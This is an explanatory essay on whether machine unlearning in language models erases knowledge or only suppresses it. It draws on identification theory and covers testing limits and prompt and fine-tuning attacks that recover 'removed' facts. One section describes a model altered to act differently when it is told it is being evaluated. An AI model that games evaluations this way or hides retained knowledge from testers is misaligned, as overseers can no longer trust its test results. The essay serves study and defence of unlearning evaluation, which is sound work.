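# Identifying whether a language model's knowledge was erased or suppressed

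## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a language model?

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing particular data, facts or abilities from a trained machine-learning model. Researchers first worked on it for privacy, so that a company could honour a deletion request without retraining its model from scratch. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers now also aim to remove dangerous knowledge and copyrighted text.

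Developers usually judge success by asking the model questions and checking that it no longer gives the answers. A model can pass this test because the knowledge was erased, so that the numbers that make up the model no longer carry information about the forgotten facts. It can also pass because the knowledge was suppressed, so that the information is still there but the model does not express it. A suppressed fact can return after a cleverly worded question or a little more training, but an erased fact returns only if somebody supplies it again. Telling the two apart is difficult, partly because people use "removed" to mean several different things.

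### How a model holds a fact

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes these probabilities using its weights, often billions of numbers, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. The intermediate results at each layer are called activations, and they are computed anew for every input. Training sets the weights through gradient descent, which adjusts them a little at a time to make the tokens that came next in the training text more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to give a trained model a particular behavior, such as declining certain requests.

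Training does not store a fact in one identifiable place. If ten thousand documents mention that the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948, each of them changes a great many weights very slightly, and so does every other document. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that nobody can locate and delete a training example in a model's weights the way they can delete a row in a database. A developer can instead delete the example from the training data and train a new model, but that is far more expensive.

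The forget set is the data or facts that a model should lose, and the retain set is the data or facts it should keep. The base model is the model before the removal procedure, and the unlearned model is the model after it. The retrained reference is a model trained in the same way as the base model but without the forget set. For the largest models, this reference is mostly hypothetical because hardly anyone can afford to train one.

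### Why developers want knowledge gone

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. Many researchers think this right extends to models trained on the data, although Bogen and colleagues note that this is still open to debate. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical case as a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. Copyright holders make a similar demand. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

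The highest-stakes reason to remove knowledge is to prevent misuse. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusal. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed removal as a deeper defence, arguing that "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge". This is false if the model still contains the knowledge and has only been trained not to reveal it.

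### The main removal methods

The simplest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the forget set. Researchers often call this the gold standard. Schemes such as SISA split the training data into parts and save intermediate copies of the model, so that a deletion requires repeating only part of the training. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), even this overhead is prohibitive for large language models.

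Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the answers in the forget set less probable. It has no natural stopping point, and the model's general abilities collapse if it goes on too long, so developers usually train on the retain set at the same time.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a fix for that collapse. It adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats each forget-set answer as the worse half of a pair that has no better half. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to the answer, divided by the probability that the base model gave it. The loss for that answer is (2/β)·log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive setting, and its slope is the gradient-ascent slope multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). That factor equals 1 at the start, when r = 1, and falls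 towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so training gradually stops pushing the answer's probability down.

In representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the developer fine-tunes a few of the lower layers so that text about the unwanted subject produces a fixed pattern of noise in the activations, while other text produces the same activations as before. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports that once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the distortion spreads to every token after it.

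Developers also fine-tune models to reply "I don't know" or add filters that block certain outputs. Ren and colleagues sort all such methods by intention, classing gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU, refusal training and filters as attempts at suppression. A method may not do what it was intended to do, and they conclude that gradient ascent mostly trains a model to treat forget-set material as a signal to behave ignorantly.

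### Six claims

A developer who reports that knowledge has gone from a model could be making any of six claims.

1. *Tested silence.* The model does not produce the knowledge on the inputs that somebody tried.
2. *Prompt resistance.* No input brings the knowledge out, however contrived.
3. *Fine-tuning resistance.* Further training within a stated budget (so many examples, so many steps) does not bring it back.
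4. *Erasure.* The weights carry no information about it.
5. *Retraining match.* The unlearned model is indistinguishable from the retrained reference.
6. *Non-use.* The developer never trained the model on the data.

Erasure needs a more exact statement than this, and Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, supply one. Their example is the question whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Now imagine a history in which it is 1949 and the training documents give that year instead. If the removal has worked, the weights that come out of it should not differ in any predictable way between the two histories. They may differ by luck, because training involves random choices, but the year should make no difference. Write Y for the answer, θ for the weights after the original training and U for the removal procedure.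 The procedure fully removes the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Mutual information is measured in bits. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, the answer carries one bit, and a base model that reliably gives the year contains nearly all of it. If the mutual information is zero, even an ideal reader of the weights with unlimited time could only guess at random. A trace that lets such a reader guess correctly three times in four amounts to at least 0.19 bits. The definition suits facts with an answer that can be substituted for Y, but it is much harder to apply to a skill such as writing code. It also describes a procedure across all its possible runs, whereas a developer has only one file of weights from one run.

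Erasure in this sense implies both prompt resistance and fine-tuning resistance. By the data-processing inequality, prompting the model or training it further cannot yield more information about the year than the weights contained, unless the prompts or new training texts supply it. However, a model can have both kinds of resistance without the knowledge having been erased.

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) formally defines retraining match. Because training involves chance, the definition compares the probability distribution of models that the removal procedure might produce with the distribution of models that training on the retain set might produce. The match is exact if the two distributions are identical. A common looser version allows a tolerance, set by ε and δ. For any set of possible models, the probability that the unlearned model is in the set may be at most e^ε times the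 probability that the retrained reference is, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the match is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, either probability may be at most about 10% larger than the other. Researchers can also compare the models' behaviour instead of their weights, but this supports a weaker claim because two models with quite different weights can give the same answers.

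### What the standard test sets measure

Most published results on unlearning rely on a few test sets, two of which are especially common. One of these, WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), covers the misuse case. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the set asked instead about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. Each question has four choices, so guessing scores about 25%. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) quote a typical result for RMU, in which a small open model's score on the biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9%.

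A drop that large shows that the model fails one kind of question when tested. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use, and they added some checks that attacked the model or read its activations. The score alone doesn't support that inference. WMDP also has no model retrained without the relevant documents to compare against, because nobody has identified which of the original training documents taught the model virology.

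TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this problem by using invented facts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on the profiles, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the model learned the facts in one short, known stage, the researcher can repeat that stage without the forget set and obtain a real retrained reference with little computation. The researcher then calculates a "truth ratio" for each model, which is the average probability it gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded right one. A statistical test checks whether the ratios of the unlearned model and the reference could come from the same distribution. TOFU therefore provides evidence about retraining match, at least for behaviour on those questions.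 Yoon and colleagues complain that several later papers use TOFU without the reference and count only how often the model fails to give the right answer, which measures only tested silence.

Neither set is a perfect substitute for real deletion. Facts about invented authors, learned in a short fine-tuning run, may be stored in the weights quite differently from facts that appeared thousands of times in a model's original training data.

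### How the claims come apart

Suppose a developer wants to remove the WHO's founding year from a model and adds a filter that blocks any answer containing "1948". The year no longer appears in tests, so the filter achieves tested silence. But a user may still get the year by asking for it in Roman numerals. The filter also provides no fine-tuning resistance, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter and doesn't even need to fine-tune it. If the developer instead trains the model to refuse, the refusal is a little harder to bypass, but Deeb and Roger list fine-tuning on a handful of examples among the attacks that defeat it.

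Knowledge that no prompt can recover may still be recoverable by fine-tuning. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses "erasure" for knowledge that no prompt, password or trigger recovers, and it counts RMU and NPO as meeting this definition, while accepting that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. The definition is coherent and useful for a model that people can reach only through a chat window, but meeting it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Even the claim that RMU resists prompts is questionable, because Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people jailbroke RMU models by hand after many automated attacks had failed.

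A model might resist fine-tuning on a hundred examples but not on ten thousand, so a claim of resistance means little unless the developer states how many examples were used. Knowledge can also remain in a model after a particular attempt to recover it fails. Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining by fine-tuning on other facts, but they warn that their test might miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model.

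A model can have knowledge erased and still differ from a reference model retrained without that knowledge. Setting every weight to zero would erase the year perfectly, but the result would not resemble the retrained reference. Real methods also remove too much, though to a lesser degree. The method that Li and colleagues tested in one version of their paper, a relative of RMU, also removed introductory virology and computer security, which a model trained on ordinary textbooks would have known.

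The reverse case, where retraining match holds but erasure fails, matters more. Suppose the developer retrains the model after removing every sentence that states the WHO's founding year from the data, but one retained article mentions that the organisation marked its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. The new model can get 1948 by subtraction. Retraining match holds by construction, since the new model is the retrained reference. Erasure fails because, if the WHO had been founded in 1949, the article would have put the anniversary in 1999 and the weights would have been different. The founding year is an inferable fact, meaning one that can be worked out from the retained data, so even the retrained reference contains at least some knowledge of it.

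The two claims conflict when a fact can be inferred from the retained data. A developer who wants to match a retrained model must leave the fact in the model, while one who wants erasure must depart from that reference or remove more of the data. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by restricting their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. If a fact cannot be inferred from the retained data, an exact match in the weights implies erasure, because nothing about the retrained reference depends on the answer.

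Deciding how much more to cut is hard. Bogen and colleagues discuss an image model that must not draw Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted pictures from its training data leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form would probably work, but the model would lose most of its usefulness. In their more worrying privacy example, a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of many similar people. When a user types in that person's age and address, the model generalises from the others and correctly guesses the person's health, even though it wasn't trained on that person's records.

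A retraining match can also hold for data that the developer did use. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model predicts an example's given label when the example was in its training data, minus that probability when it was not. A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because no model would guess that label without training on the example. A picture of a cat labelled "cat" scores near zero. If every example in the forget set has a negligible score and almost no influence on the model's other predictions, the developer can satisfy retraining match by leaving the model unchanged. The model then still answers every question about the forget set, and the claim that the developer did not use the data is false.

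### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Feng and colleagues find three meanings of "unlearning" in the literature. Exact unlearning aims for a model equivalent to the retrained reference, approximate unlearning aims for one statistically close to it, and heuristic unlearning aims for one that refuses to produce certain content, much as ordinary safety training does. Yoon and colleagues want to stop using the same name for retraining equivalence and control of outputs. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a retrained model on a precisely specified forget set, and call other methods suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal, depending on what they do. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*. They count many recent techniques as adding knowledge rather than removing it, because these techniques feed a model wrong or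 irrelevant information about the target.

The best argument for the strict usage is that a model can stop answering questions from its training data and still keep the abilities it gained from them. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains its model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from another company's model, and must later unlearn them. The company could make its model decline every problem in that collection and pass the usual tests. But if the stolen solutions had made the model better at mathematics in general, it would still be better. A model retrained without them would not have that improvement, which may be all that the data's owner objects to.

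Yoon and colleagues respond to three objections that have some force. The first is that exposure is the only danger in many deployments, so a model that reliably does not answer is good enough. They agree that this is often sufficient, and ask only that developers call it by another name. The second is that almost no one can retrain a frontier model for comparison. They reply that a cheaper stand-in is acceptable if the developer says what it is, and that a goal should not be redefined because it is hard to reach. The third is that a retrained model may still answer the forbidden questions using what it learned from other sources. They think it should, because the developer was entitled to use those sources.

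That last reply shows the limits of the definition. It is sound for a deletion request, but a bioweapon recipe is still dangerous if the model worked the steps out from authorised textbooks. Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate words for the two cases. "Untraining", which they apply to privacy requests, removes the influence of the specific examples in the forget set. "Unlearning", which they apply to dangerous knowledge, removes the whole concept that those examples illustrate. The reference for unlearning is a model trained without any example of the concept, including those the developer never managed to list. Yoon and colleagues insist on using "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues say should not have that name.

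Neither proposal has become standard, and the choice of word matters less than whether a developer says what it is claiming. Researchers widely agree that controlling outputs is a legitimate aim, distinct from removing knowledge. Ren and colleagues go furthest in its favour, arguing that suppression can take priority over true removal where it meets the practical requirement. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety does not strictly require erasure, since knowledge that is hard enough to reach may be safe enough. They still recommend aiming for erasure, because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to assess directly and developers have tended to overestimate it.

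## Why can two models that give the same answers differ in what they know?

Two models can give the same answer to every question anyone could ask, even though only one still contains the facts it was meant to forget. Asking more questions can settle some claims about a model, but it can't confirm erasure. Identification theory, which developed mainly in economics, explains how this can happen. It distinguishes between what an observer could learn with more data and what no amount of the same kind of data would reveal.

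### What identification means

The textbook example is supply and demand. Suppose an economist records the price and quantity of iron sold each month. Each record is the point where that month's supply and demand curves cross, so the records do not show either curve on its own. According to Lewbel's survey of the field, *The Identification Zoo* (2018), Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifting demand. More sales records of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake.

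Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution they came from, and more observations make this step more reliable. The second goes from that distribution to the mechanism that produced it. Identification concerns only the second step, so theorists ask what an observer with unlimited data would still not know.

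*The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) defines two mechanisms as observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observations. A characteristic of the true mechanism is identified if it has the same value in every equivalent mechanism that the investigator considers possible. Lewbel lists several other early definitions, including Thomas Rothenberg's from 1971, and counts more than two dozen terms for types of identification.

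For example, suppose an observer learns only that two numbers add up to 10. Neither number is identified, but their average is, because it equals 5 for every possible pair. If the observer also assumes that neither number is negative, the first number must lie between 0 and 10. That range is its identified set, all the values that remain possible given the observations and assumptions. If the observer could also measure the difference between the numbers, both would be identified.

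Charles Manski and other economists developed the study of partial identification, in which data narrow down a quantity without fixing its value. Unlearning tests often produce data like this. For example, a tester might ask a model about 800 of the 1,000 facts in a forget set, none of which could be guessed, and find that it gets 40 right. The model could get anywhere from none to all of the other 200 right, so its total would be between 40 and 240. If the tester picked the 800 at random, the total is probably close to 50. But the weights could still contain between 40 and 1,000 of the facts, and random selection doesn't narrow that range, because any fact the model did not give may still be in the weights.

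### Sorting models by what a tester can see

Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, reduce all such problems to three things: a set of possibilities, a rule for what the observer would see under each, and a rule for the value of the quantity of interest under each. For an unlearned model, the possibilities are the sets of weights the developer might have produced. What the tester sees depends on their access to the model. Black-box access shows only the model's responses to prompts, grey-box access adds limited further access, such as token probabilities or a fine-tuning service, and white-box access shows the weights and activations. The quantity of interest is whether some claim is true, for example that the weights contain no trace of the WHO's founding year.

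Each kind of access therefore sorts the possible models into classes whose members the tester cannot tell apart. A claim is identified if it is true of every model in the class or false of every one. Unlimited black-box access is enough to identify prompt resistance, because prompt resistance depends only on what the model outputs. Erasure is not identified if a class contains both a model that still has the knowledge and one that does not.

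A tester can learn more by getting more access to the models or by making more assumptions. Two models that always give the same answers may assign different probabilities to the answers they did not give, so a tester who can see those probabilities can tell the models apart. Assumptions rule out some models. For example, if the tester assumes that every fact in a model's weights affects at least one of its answers, then a fact that affects none of them must have been erased.

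Koopmans and Reiersol warn against choosing assumptions for their convenience, and the assumption that a model's weights contain no unused facts would be very convenient. In their view, scientific honesty requires an investigator to base assumptions on prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps on simplicity, but not on a wish to make some quantity identifiable. They also explain that data can test an assumption only if it rules out some pattern of observations that would otherwise be possible. The assumption about unused facts rules out no such pattern, because for every model with unused facts there is another that lacks them and behaves identically, so no black-box test can count against it.

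Computer scientists found the same limit in much simpler machines. In 1956 Edward Moore studied what an experimenter could learn about the inside of a sealed machine by feeding in symbols and recording the output. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, give an example of two differently wired machines with ten internal states each. Neither can imitate the other step by step, but each can reproduce the other's output on every sequence of inputs. Calude and colleagues also prove that machines which can reproduce each other's behaviour all reduce to the same smallest machine when the states that no input can distinguish are merged. An experimenter can therefore reconstruct at best this smallest machine, and not any redundant parts of the real one. Knowledge that a language model never uses is a redundant part in this sense.

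When two models give the same answers, an experimenter can look for a different kind of experiment to tell them apart. *On Structural Identifiability*, a 1970 paper in a mathematical biology journal, addressed the problem of which experiments would uniquely determine a system's internal connections. For a language model, fine-tuning is an obvious experiment to try.

### A model with a closed gate

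Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the birth years of 100 private people. The unlearned model, which we can call model A, computes

r(x) + g·k(x)

Here x is the prompt, and the result is a score for every possible answer, with higher scores making an answer more probable. The function k is a table of the 100 birth years. For a question about when one of these people was born, k gives 10 points to the correct year, and for any other prompt it gives none. The function r is the rest of the model. A single weight, g, gates the table. It was 1 in the base model, and the removal procedure set it to 0. Model B has no table and computes only r(x).

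When the prompt asks for one of the birth years, r gives 8 points to "I don't know" and 0 points to each of 100 possible years. A language model turns scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With the gate open, the correct year scores 10 and has a probability of about 88%. With the gate closed, "I don't know" has a probability of about 97%, and each year has about 0.03%.

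Since 0·k(x) is 0 for every prompt, A and B give every answer exactly the same score. A tester therefore can't distinguish them by asking questions, however many or ingenious, even if the interface displays token probabilities. Their weights still differ. If each person is equally likely to have been born in any of the 100 years, one birth year is about 6.6 bits of information, and A's weights contain about 664 bits about the forget set, while B's contain none. By Deeb and Roger's definition of erasure, deleting the table succeeds completely and closing the gate fails completely.

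Many other models give the same answers as A and B. The table behind the closed gate could hold 37 of the correct birth years, or 100 wrong ones, without changing any answer. The identified set for the number of correct years in the weights therefore still runs from 0 to 100, as it did before the tester asked anything.

A tester can use fine-tuning to tell A from B by training each model on 80 of the birth years and then asking for the other 20. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would help with the training examples. In A, opening the gate slightly helps with all 80 people. The slope is almost exactly 10, so with a learning rate (the step-size multiplier) of 0.1, one step moves g from 0 to about 1. The same step does not change the table, because changes to the table have no effect on the output while the gate is closed. Ignoring the step's effect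 on r, the correct year now has a probability of about 88% for all 100 people, including the 20 left out of training.

Model B can learn the 80 birth years too, but nothing in it or in the training examples reveals the other 20. If it guesses at random among 100 years, it will get an average of 0.2 right out of 20, and its chance of getting three or more right is about one in a thousand. Real birth years cluster, so a real model without the table would guess somewhat better. Even so, if A produces nearly all of the 20 years, they must have been in its weights.

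Recovering nothing proves much less. Suppose A had a separate gate for each person. Training on 80 people would open their gates and leave the other 20 closed, so A would do no better than B on those 20 people's years. Fine-tuning on these examples splits the original class, but one of the resulting classes still contains both models that have the 20 years and models that lack them.

Training might never leave a gate at exactly 0. If g were 0.01, the correct year would score 0.1 and the other years 0. An interface that displayed token probabilities would then show the correct year ranked first among the 100 years for every person on the list, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Lewbel calls a quantity generically identified when the exceptions form a vanishingly small part of the possibilities, and a gate at exactly 0 looks like such an exception.

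This is a fair point about testers who can see precise probabilities, but many testers see only the model's most probable answer. For them, every value of g below 0.8 produces "I don't know". An exact match can also be easier to reach than the toy example suggests. Many neural networks contain units that output exactly 0 whenever their input is below a threshold. If training raises a unit's threshold far enough, the unit is off for every possible prompt, and raising the threshold further doesn't change the model's output. Large language models mostly use smoother units, whose output comes extremely close to 0 instead.

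In the toy example, a removal procedure that uses ordinary training favours A over B. Suppose the developer starts with the gate open and uses gradient ascent to make the correct years less probable. All 100 facts push the gate towards 0, and each push is multiplied by 10, the number of points in the table. Each entry in the table gets a push from only one fact, multiplied by g, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the gate closes. The gate therefore moves at least 1,000 times as fast as any entry, and the model stops giving the correct years while the table is nearly intact. The example shows that training a model to stop giving answers puts little pressure on the knowledge it has stored, but it cannot show what a particular removal method does, because a real network is unlikely to have one gate for a whole forget set.

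### Missing a rare question is a different problem

Suppose the removal worked in English but not in some language that the tester rarely tries. The model still gives the birth years when asked in that language. Its outputs therefore differ from those of model B, so unlimited queries would tell the two apart, and the developer's claim of prompt resistance is false. A test of ordinary length may miss this because it contains no question in that language. In Koopmans's scheme, the difficulty lies in the first step, which is inferring the full pattern of behaviour from a limited sample.

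Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly such a test can mislead. The result uses four quantities:

- ε (epsilon) is the probability that a random test question is of the revealing kind.
- δ (delta) is the probability that a question from a real user is of that kind.
- m is the number of test questions, which the tester draws independently at random.
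- L is the difference between the average harm from a revealing question and the average harm from any other question, where harm runs from 0 to 1.

The tester wants to estimate the average harm per question once the model is in use. The model is either safe or has the rare failure, and the tester does not know which. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

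(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

All m questions miss the failure with probability (1 − ε)^m. When that happens, the tester gets the same answers the safe model would have given, and so must make the same estimate for both models. Their true levels of harm differ by at least δL, so the estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 when averaged over the two models. A simplification in Srivastava's proof weakens the bound by another factor of two, which is why the formula has a 4.

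Suppose one test question in 10,000 is in the neglected language, but the developer releases the model in a country where half of all questions are in that language. Suppose also that a revealing question does the maximum harm and other questions do none. Then ε = 1/10,000, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. With m = 1,000 test questions, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.90 and the error is at least about 0.11, which is large when the true average harm is either 0 or 0.5.

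If a fraction ε of questions reveal the failure, random testing takes 1/ε questions on average to reach the first one, or 10,000 in this case. To limit the chance of missing the failure to η (eta), a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε questions, which is about 30,000 for 95% detection and 46,000 for 99%. The test with 1,000 questions has less than a 10% chance of including a revealing question.

The most important assumption behind these figures is that the tester draws questions at random from a pool that does not resemble real use. Someone who suspected that removal might fail in other languages would try them deliberately and find the problem in minutes. Srivastava also has a result for testers who choose each question based on earlier answers, but the guaranteed error there is only (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.00002 with the same numbers. It is negligible because, in that argument, revealing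 questions are on average as rare in real use as in testing.

Srivastava also assumes that the two models behave identically on all other questions and never give the same response to a revealing question. The first assumption excludes failures that leave hints in answers to other questions, which would be easier to detect. The second excludes models that reveal the knowledge only some of the time, which would be harder to detect, although an extension of the result covers partial differences. The bounds describe the worst case, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that typical trained models have such hidden failures.

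The bounds give no information about model A. No question reveals its table, so ε and δ are both 0, and so is the guaranteed error. A tester could estimate the harm from A's answers perfectly and still not know whether A contains the table.

### A parallel result about alignment

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies identification theory to alignment, which is roughly the question of whether an AI system's behaviour follows the norms its developers intended. The main theorem assumes that the tester observes only a finite set of interactions, that models can adjust their behaviour to cues that are more common in tests than in real use, and that two hypotheses about the model agree on everything the tester observes but disagree elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test confined to those interactions can determine which hypothesis is true. Santos-Grueiro calls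 this problem normative indistinguishability.

The proof is short because it relies mainly on the third assumption, so the main question is whether such pairs exist. Santos-Grueiro offers two demonstrations. One is a simulation in which an agent has to cross a grid without touching lava. Guardrails are always visible in the test layouts but appear only half the time in use. Across 100,000 test runs, a robust agent failed 0.009% of the time, and an agent that takes risky shortcuts when guardrails are sparse failed 0.008% of the time. In use, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other agent failed 48% of the time.

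For the other demonstration, Santos-Grueiro modified Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to give one label when told in its instructions that it is being evaluated and a different label when told that it is deployed. With the original wording, it gave the intended label on every new prompt. With reworded instructions, it did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and gave neither label in two thirds of them. The switch evidently depended more on particular wording than on any general recognition of tests. Santos-Grueiro presents the model only as proof that such behaviour can exist.

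Some of this applies to knowledge too. A model's answers to a finite set of questions do not determine its answers to others, whether the questions are about its conduct or about birth years. Cues also matter here, and they make the problem of rare questions worse. If a model withheld its knowledge whenever a question looked like part of a test, a tester could ask 30,000 or 30 million such questions and learn nothing about how it answered other people.

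But the theorem does not cover model A, because even a complete record of A's behaviour would not reveal the table. Santos-Grueiro's competing hypotheses always predict different behaviour somewhere, so a complete record of the model's behaviour would show which one was right.

The remedies differ for the same reason. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in testing and in use:

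V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of responses. I is the mutual information between the cues available to the model and the setting it is in. If testers could make a test look exactly like real use, I and V would both be 0, and testers would see the same behaviour as users. This would help a lot with a model that behaves well only when tested, but not at all with A, which already behaves the same way in both settings.

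Santos-Grueiro's other suggestion, recording the model's internal activations along with its answers, is more promising for detecting knowledge. Model A still looks up the correct year before multiplying it by 0, so the year is briefly present in the activations even though it never reaches the output. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools for reading activations can guarantee anything.

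The paper also says that good behaviour in a test is not evidence of deception. Similarly, a model that fails to answer may still have the knowledge and be suppressing it, but the failure alone is no reason to believe so. How likely suppression is depends on the removal method and on the results of others' attempts to recover knowledge from models treated with it.

### Is knowledge that never reaches an output harmless?

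If A and B give the same answers to everyone, the difference between them may not seem to matter, because nobody can read a birth year that a model never produces.

This objection is correct for a model with fixed weights behind an interface, and Yoon and colleagues accept that reliably blocking the answers is often enough. A developer who will only ever offer the model this way should worry about rare questions that might draw out the suppressed knowledge, and can ignore knowledge that no question draws out.

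The objection fails once somebody can change the weights. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and so can a thief who steals private ones. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers change a model's weights without seeing them. A person who knows 80 of the birth years can fine-tune A on them to get the other 20, but cannot do this with B. A is therefore more dangerous than B when people can fine-tune it, even though the two are equally safe to talk to.

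A developer can also open the gate by accident. Suppose the gate that holds back the 100 birth years also holds back biographical facts about politicians and actors. If the developer later trains the model to be more helpful about public figures, the private birth years may return as well. The original test results would still be accurate for the tested model, but people would now be using a different one. Anyone who calls the stored knowledge harmless is therefore assuming that the weights won't change, and testing the current model can't show whether they will.

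Someone who asks a company to delete their birth year for privacy reasons may object to the company keeping it in any recoverable form, even if no customer could ever see it. They would probably not be satisfied if the company only hid their database row from the search page.

How much the stored knowledge matters also depends on how easily an attacker could get it elsewhere. If recovering a fact from the weights takes as much effort as looking it up and training the model on it again, the stored copy gives the attacker almost no advantage. This may be true of introductory virology, which is in any textbook. But the stored copy does help an attacker who has no other source for the 20 missing birth years, since they couldn't retrain the model on them.

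## What can behavioural tests still establish?

Behavioural tests can show that erasure failed, but they can't confirm that it succeeded. If a model gives a private person's birth year and could not have guessed it or got it from the prompt or the retained data, the year was in the weights. Google Research notes that auditors often have to judge a model by its answers to queries because they cannot see its internal workings or its original training data.

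Even a correct answer may not show that the model still has the knowledge, because the model may have guessed or the prompt may contain the answer. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) includes a planted secret so predictable that a program with no access to the model recovers it just as often. A tester therefore needs answers that are hard to guess, or enough correct ones to rule out luck.

### Changing only the prompt

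Early black-box studies found that simple changes of wording could raise an unlearned model's score. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024) tested RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, on two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. It translated the questions, rewrote them as poems, replaced technical terms, or put five solved questions from another subject in front. A Llama model scored 71.0% on the WMDP biology questions before LLMU. Afterwards, it scored 3.0% in English and 37.4% in Hindi.

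Their largest relative increase, 1,750%, was a rise from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity questions in Farsi, which is still worse than guessing. Scores can fall below chance because refusals and gibberish count as wrong answers. On the questions it answered, the model was right 51.4% of the time in English and 46.8% in Farsi. Translation mainly made it answer more often, and the English answers already suggested it still had the knowledge.

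In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by scoring an answer in the wrong format as a guess, worth 25%. They also checked which of the four options the model considered most probable, whatever it wrote. They tried eight removal methods on the WMDP biology questions. The base model scored 66.5%, and both RMU and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) lowered the score to about 30%. When they put irrelevant Hindi text before each question, the ELM model scored 57.3%, so its margin over guessing was almost four fifths of the base model's. The Hindi text couldn't have supplied the answers, so ELM had left much of the knowledge in the weights.

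No prompt had a comparable effect on RMU or on TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance). However, TAR and three of the other methods that withstood the prompts also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. The prompts may have failed on those models partly because the models had become worse at answering questions of any kind.

RMU did much worse in a broader test the following year. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a set of facts in one language, removed the facts in that language, and then asked about them in 173 other combinations of language and script. Access is 0% when the unlearned model gives the right answer the same probability as a retrained reference does, and 100% when it gives the same probability as the base model. RMU reduced access to about 0% in the language of removal, but only 18% of the other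 languages reached 90% removal, and the model kept 75.4% of its access in the worst one.

Even the script of a question can affect whether a removed fact reappears. In one case, Skow and colleagues removed a fact using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in that alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Hindi's own script. These models learned the facts by fine-tuning, whereas Jang and colleagues tested knowledge from the original training, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But RMU's resistance to a dozen or so English-centred prompts was weak evidence about other prompts.

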